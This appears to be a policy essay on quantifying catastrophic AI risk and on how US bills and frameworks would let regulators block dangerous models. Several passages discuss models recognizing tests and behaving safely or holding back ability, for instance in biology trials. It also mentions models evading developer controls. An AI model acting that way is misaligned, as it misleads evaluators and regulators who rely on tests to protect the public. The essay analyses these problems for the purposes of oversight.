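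Suppose testers run 1,000 trials and see no dangerous behavior. If the model acts the same way in tests and in ordinary use, the testers can be 95 percent confident that it behaves dangerously less than 0.3 percent of the time. But if it identifies 960 of the trials as tests and always behaves safely in those, only the other 40 are evidence of how it acts in ordinary use. At the same confidence level, the testers could then rule out only rates above about 7 percent.

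A model that suspects it is being tested may or may not behave differently, and testers often can't tell which. Suspicion can also distort tests of ability. When Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than its predecessor in Anthropic's biology trials, Anterola and colleagues noted that it might have recognized the trial and held back, or that the difference could be due to chance. Both kinds of distortion make a model look safer than it is, so running more of the same tests doesn't remove the error. More realistic tests and monitoring of actual use would help, though monitoring may come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

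### How a company can report a risk of zero

A company that collects little data can report a risk of zero if the law accepts observed frequency as the probability. Gasiola and colleagues call such tactics "risk hacking" and describe more cautious estimates. One is an upper confidence bound, which is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the results. The table compares three ways to estimate the risk from tests in which nothing went wrong. The Bayesian estimate starts by assuming that every possible rate is equally likely.

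| Tests without harm | Observed frequency | Bayesian estimate | Upper bound (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8.3% | 26% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.98% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 0 | 1 in 1 million | 3 in 1 million |

An upper bound reverses the incentive, because a company that tests less has to report a higher risk. After 100 clean tests, the observed frequency and the Bayesian estimate are both below a 1 percent floor, but the upper bound is above it. A company that had to report all three couldn't quietly pick the most convenient one.

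Upper bounds work for events that testers can repeat, such as attempts to get around a safeguard, but not for catastrophes. Three years without a catastrophe would rule out only yearly probabilities above 63 percent. Upper bounds also burden small companies, which may have harmless products but too little money for thousands of tests. An analyst who used the upper bound for every stage of a long chain would greatly exaggerate the total probability. Simulating the whole chain and taking a high percentile of the result is better.

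A company could still choose easy tests, so someone else should set the conditions. Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards once a model completes the simulated network attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with the number of attempts and the computing budget fixed beforehand. In practice, a single success would trigger this requirement. But a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing ten attempts in a row, and less than a 1 percent chance of failing a hundred. If a regulator let companies choose the number of attempts, they could therefore largely determine whether the requirement applied.

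*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes a possible arrangement in which developers would calculate the risk, independent experts would audit the calculations, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. Another proposal, *CENTRY* (2026), would set a separate limit for the risk from each part of an AI system and update the risk estimates as monitoring data came in.

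Jackson and colleagues propose that several groups calculate the same risk in different ways, as climate scientists do. If the results agree, regulators can have more confidence in them, and if they disagree, the differences show which assumptions matter. Even if the results differ tenfold, the same safeguard might rank first in all of them. Agreement is weaker evidence if every group relies on the same tests and an AI model detected that it was being tested in all of them.

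### A rough number or none

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities. It compares AI to the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to consult before its fatal launch. Murray and colleagues add that numbers allow people to discover their mistakes. If a company predicts that AI will multiply cybercrime losses by ten and they barely change, the prediction was clearly wrong, but a prediction that losses will rise "significantly" could be defended after almost any result.

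*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that workshop participants worried about the opposite mistake, which is to trust a detailed calculation because it looks accurate, even when small changes in poorly supported assumptions would transform the result. The 8.4 percent in the cyberattack example appears precise to a tenth of a point, but the direct test gave 60 percent. Murray and colleagues' argument about learning from mistakes is also weakest for catastrophes, because the event that would prove an estimate wrong is the one the law is supposed to prevent.

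Caputo and colleagues propose a compromise that uses numbers where modeling is possible and systematic scenarios where the margin of error is unacceptably large. The margin is too large when the range of estimates crosses the legal threshold. The estimate of expected harm from public access to a model like Mythos Preview stays far above $1 billion a year across the plausible range of cybercrime losses, so a law based on expected harm could use it. The chance of a single billion-dollar incident might be 1 in 380 or several percent, so a law with a 1 percent floor could not rely on that estimate. A law with a floor of 1 in 10,000 could, because both values are above it.

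A range with stated assumptions is therefore more useful to a regulator than one exact figure. Wisakanto and colleagues' broad bands also work better with a sliding scale than with a fixed floor of 1 percent, because the probability the scale requires can change a thousandfold between a disaster that kills hundreds and one that kills millions.

Even a broad range for the probability of losing control of an AI system would rest mostly on judgment. If a law made safeguards depend on that probability, companies would have an incentive to choose a low estimate. Capability tests and duties to investigate are better triggers for safeguards, although they too are weaker when a model can detect that it is being tested.

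## What a government must prove to stop a model

An uncertain risk estimate matters far more when a government wants to take a model away from its developer and users than when a law only requires a company to investigate a danger. In a dispute over blocking a model, one side has to lose even if the evidence is inconclusive. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois avoid this problem because none of them lets an official block a model for being too dangerous. Two federal proposals from 2026 would allow it. Both use the states' figures of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but they would require very different proof.

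### Two bills and a framework

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that under the bill's main test, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophic harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not contain the word "imminent".

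Under Anthropic's AI bill, independent evaluators, whom the AI companies could pay, would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. Commerce would then have to petition a federal court for an order blocking the model and make its own case. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how much the order would harm the developer, users and the public. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

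The main rival bill is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce stop the development, release or internal use of a model without going to court first. The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending". The bill's definition of catastrophic risk keeps the states' words "foreseeable and material".

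The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. Unless the danger was too urgent, the developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem before the order. After the order, the developer could demand a hearing inside the department, where the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence". Courts could intervene at this stage only on constitutional claims. To keep restrictions in place after the provisional order expired, the Secretary would need to issue a final order with written facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding. A federal court in Washington could set it aside only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

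The FRONTIER Act also contains a test that weighs probability against severity. The largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers, who would judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. But the test covers only risks that are already "foreseeable and material", and failing it would not by itself let the Secretary stop a model. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

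Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would put the burden of proof on developers. Her framework, described in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), would have NIST, a federal standards agency, write measurable safety standards for systems that "could cause catastrophic harm". Companies could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met those standards. Cantwell published the framework on October 7 as a statement of principles, not a bill, so its effect would depend on the details Congress and NIST added.

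### What "imminent" adds

"Imminent" can mean that the harm will happen soon or that the threat already exists. Only the first meaning excludes nearly all tail risks.

US hazardous-waste law uses something close to the second. It allows lawsuits over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a restaurant company had cleaned up oil-contaminated soil and later sued the site's former owners for the cost. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the law requires a threat that exists now, but added that the harm may come later. In *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt* (2006), which concerned mercury that a chemical plant had released into a river, a federal appeals court required only a reasonable prospect of serious harm from a near-term threat.

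If a court treated AI models like buried waste, a model that could help someone make a pathogen would be an imminent danger as soon as people could use it, even if an attack was unlikely in any given year. The FRONTIER Act makes this reading easy because it defines "imminent" to include a "present" risk. "Imminent" would then exclude very little, and "material" would set the minimum probability. Under the Anthropic draft, Commerce could make the same argument, but the developer would have a better reply. The appeals court in the mercury case relied on the words "may" and "endangerment", which both suggest only a possibility.

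The developer could point to pesticide law instead. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1972), the D.C. Circuit said that an "imminent hazard" does not require a crisis, only a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the year or two that a full review would take. This test gives the government leeway on timing, but a 1-in-500 chance of harm would not meet it.

Pesticide law can set a strict test for emergencies because officials have a slower procedure for other dangers. If a pesticide is dangerous but not an imminent hazard, EPA can still cancel its registration after a full review. Workplace safety law is similar. The Labor Department has to petition a court to shut down an imminent danger, much as Commerce would under the Anthropic draft, but it can also set safety standards for less urgent dangers. Neither AI bill gives officials a slower way to stop a model. A model that was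 very dangerous but not imminently so could therefore stay on the market indefinitely, so the meaning of "imminent" matters much more than it does for pesticides.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, objected that evaluators would need no license and have no standards to meet, so they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. If evaluators had not looked hard for danger, Commerce would also have little evidence to present in any later court case.

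Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". His best argument is that the draft would require the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but does not mention the harm from leaving it available. A judge who had just found an imminent risk of mass death would presumably consider that harm anyway, but developers would argue that Congress had left it out on purpose.

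Calvin also thinks the draft would make it harder for a court to restrict a model, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending one over catastrophic risk. Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards for what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress. The FRONTIER Act would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, but would give Commerce some power to update the federal rules.

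The case for the draft rests largely on what happened to Anthropic in June 2026. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by blocking everyone's access to them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the administration had given no public explanation. LawAI called the result a de facto licensing regime and concluded that Congress urgently needed to legislate, whether or not the decision had been wise. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A company in that position has good reason to want a judge to check the evidence before an official can shut down its main product.

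Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, gives Anthropic some credit because a test that a court can enforce is far more useful than voluntary principles, but warns that companies tend to propose limits they can meet. Hashim, a severe critic, still prefers Anthropic's draft to the FRONTIER Act on company security, escapes from containment and automated AI research.

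The events of June are a strong argument for requiring reasons, evidence and review by a judge, but a weaker one for telling the judge to ignore the agency's expertise. The FRONTIER Act already requires written findings. It also makes its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Its weak point is that a vindictive Secretary could use a provisional order to keep a product off the market for six weeks before any judge looked at the evidence. Congress could fix that by allowing court review within days, without making judges decide the science from scratch.

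Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cimino said the draft turned the company's earlier policy proposals into legislative language and did not include everything it wanted. Mowshowitz replied that a company that circulates a bill shows what compromise it would accept, and that this bill would be unacceptable. Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised text since. The promised revision may not change the court's role, because Anthropic also objected in Senate negotiations to giving Commerce an ongoing power to block models, according to a Punchbowl report summarized by Newsquawk.

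### How judges review an agency that acts on a tail risk

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. For the previous forty years, they had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of unclear words. If the FRONTIER Act became law, Commerce could announce that any yearly risk above 1 in 10,000 was "material", but a court that thought the best reading was 1 in 100 could set aside every order based on a smaller risk.

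Congress can avoid this by expressly authorizing an agency to define a term. Judges then check only that the agency acted reasonably and stayed within its authority. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce rulemaking power over safety plans, verifiers and other matters, but not express power to define "material". It mentions methods that the Secretary may publish for assessing models, but a method for estimating a risk does not determine how large the risk must be to count as material. Congress could give Commerce the power to decide that by adding one sentence to the bill.

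Judges defer more to agencies on facts and predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court said they should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. This would help a Secretary who dismissed a tail risk as much as one who acted on it. The Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment.

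The Secretary of Commerce would face even less legal risk by doing nothing. The FRONTIER Act says that the Secretary "may" issue an order, and under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. People harmed by a danger the Secretary neglected would therefore have much less access to the courts than a developer whose model the Secretary had blocked.

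#### The major questions doctrine

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the major questions doctrine to reject an EPA plan to move electricity generation away from coal, because Congress had not clearly authorized such a large change. An agency that restricted AI models under an old, broadly worded law could face the same objection. Lawyers disagree, however, about how far the doctrine applies to national security, which an administration would probably cite as its justification.

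The FRONTIER Act would largely remove this obstacle for an order against a particular model, because it explicitly grants the power to issue one. It would give much less support to an order that halted every frontier model on the ground that their small risks add up. Each order has to identify the developer, the models and the practices that create the danger, and a court might want clearer permission before it let the Secretary stop a whole industry.

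The rule that makes emergency orders the only route applies only to actions that officials take because of an *imminent* catastrophic risk. An agency could apparently still use any power an older statute gave it over a slower danger. It might then have more freedom to act against a disaster expected in ten years than against one that could happen tomorrow.

### One model under each proposal

Suppose a company has released a model with a 1-in-500 chance each year of helping a novice start a pandemic that kills 1 million people, or 2,000 expected deaths a year. The 1-in-500 figure is an average. Experts think there is a 40 percent chance that the model gives novices real help, in which case the yearly risk is 1 in 200, and a 60 percent chance that it gives no useful help, in which case the risk is zero.

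#### Anthropic's draft

The harm is large enough and comes from a biological weapon, so it meets those parts of the test. But if "imminent" means that a disaster is likely soon, Commerce loses on that requirement alone, because the chance of a pandemic in the next 90 days is only about 1 in 2,000.

Even if the court accepts that a present threat is enough, it has to decide the facts without deferring to Commerce. Under the ordinary civil standard, Commerce would have to show that the model probably helps novices, and the model probably doesn't. The court would then find no risk at all, as with the two theories about scenario C, so the burden of proof would exclude a danger that the definition might include.

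A judge could avoid this by treating the experts' doubt as part of the risk. Commerce would then have to prove only that, on the available evidence, the yearly chance is probably around 1 in 500. This is the better approach for catastrophes, because it doesn't treat a 40 percent chance of serious danger as zero. But judges are used to deciding which side's account is true, so a legislature that wanted them to count doubt as part of the risk should write that into the law.

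Commerce could also lose when the court considers the harm an order would cause. At the $7 million per life used earlier, the expected deaths amount to a loss of $14 billion a year. If blocking the model would cost its developer and users $20 billion a year, a court could refuse the order even after weighing both sides fairly. A narrower order might survive. If limiting access to vetted users cost $2 billion and removed nine-tenths of the risk, it would prevent $12.6 billion in expected losses. Calvin's objection matters most here because the draft directs the judge to count the $2 billion cost but does not mention the $12.6 billion in prevented losses.

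#### The FRONTIER Act

The Secretary would have emergency power over this model only if it took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer. Commerce could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it.

If the model is large enough, the case depends mainly on how the court reads "material". The court would reject the order if it set the floor at 1 percent a year, but would accept that the risk qualifies if it set the floor at 1 in 1,000. The 60 percent chance that the model is harmless would be a smaller problem for the government than under the Anthropic draft. The bill does not define "adequate evidence", but federal contracting rules use the phrase for suspending a company suspected of misconduct. There it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is less than proof that the misconduct probably happened.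 If courts borrowed that meaning, a well-supported 40 percent chance that the model is dangerous might be enough. When a judge later reviewed the final order, the Secretary would have to defend it as reasonable, but would not have to persuade the judge that the model was dangerous.

The Secretary could also choose a narrow order, such as one that applies only to certain users or only until the company adds specified safeguards. But the order would be hard to keep in force, because the Secretary would have to make a new finding every 90 days, probably with no new sign of danger. Even if the 1-in-500 estimate were exactly right, there would be a 99 percent chance of five years without a disaster. A new Secretary could easily take those years as proof that their predecessor had exaggerated the risk.

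#### Cantwell's framework

Nobody would have to prove how likely a pandemic was. NIST might set a standard that a model must not guide novices through making a dangerous virus, and an auditor would test the model before release. If the results left a 40 percent chance that the model could give such guidance, a strict standard would keep it off the market until the developer produced better evidence.

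The framework would still miss the danger if NIST had no standard for it, the auditor was careless, or the model recognized the test and hid its ability. It would also block harmless models, which the two bills mostly avoid doing. Of every ten models with evidence like this, six would be harmless, and people couldn't use them until their developers showed that they were.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would also rely on standards. Its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. ARI would hold each company's safety plan to minimum federal standards. If Congress gave the Commerce Department power to enforce those standards, the department could act against an inadequate plan without first proving that the model would probably kill anyone.

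| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that affect the probability floor | "Foreseeable" and "imminent" | "Foreseeable and material"; "present or impending" | "Could cause catastrophic harm" |
| Who has to make the case | Commerce, before the model is blocked | Commerce, but a provisional order can come first | The developer, before release |
| Who judges the evidence | A court, without deference | Commerce, with limited court review | An independent auditor |
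| Who benefits if the evidence is evenly balanced | The developer | Probably Commerce | Probably the public, if the standard is strict |
| Where the case against the 1-in-500 model could fail | Timing, proof that the model helps novices, or the cost of an order | Computing power, the meaning of "material", or renewal | A missing standard or an unreliable test |
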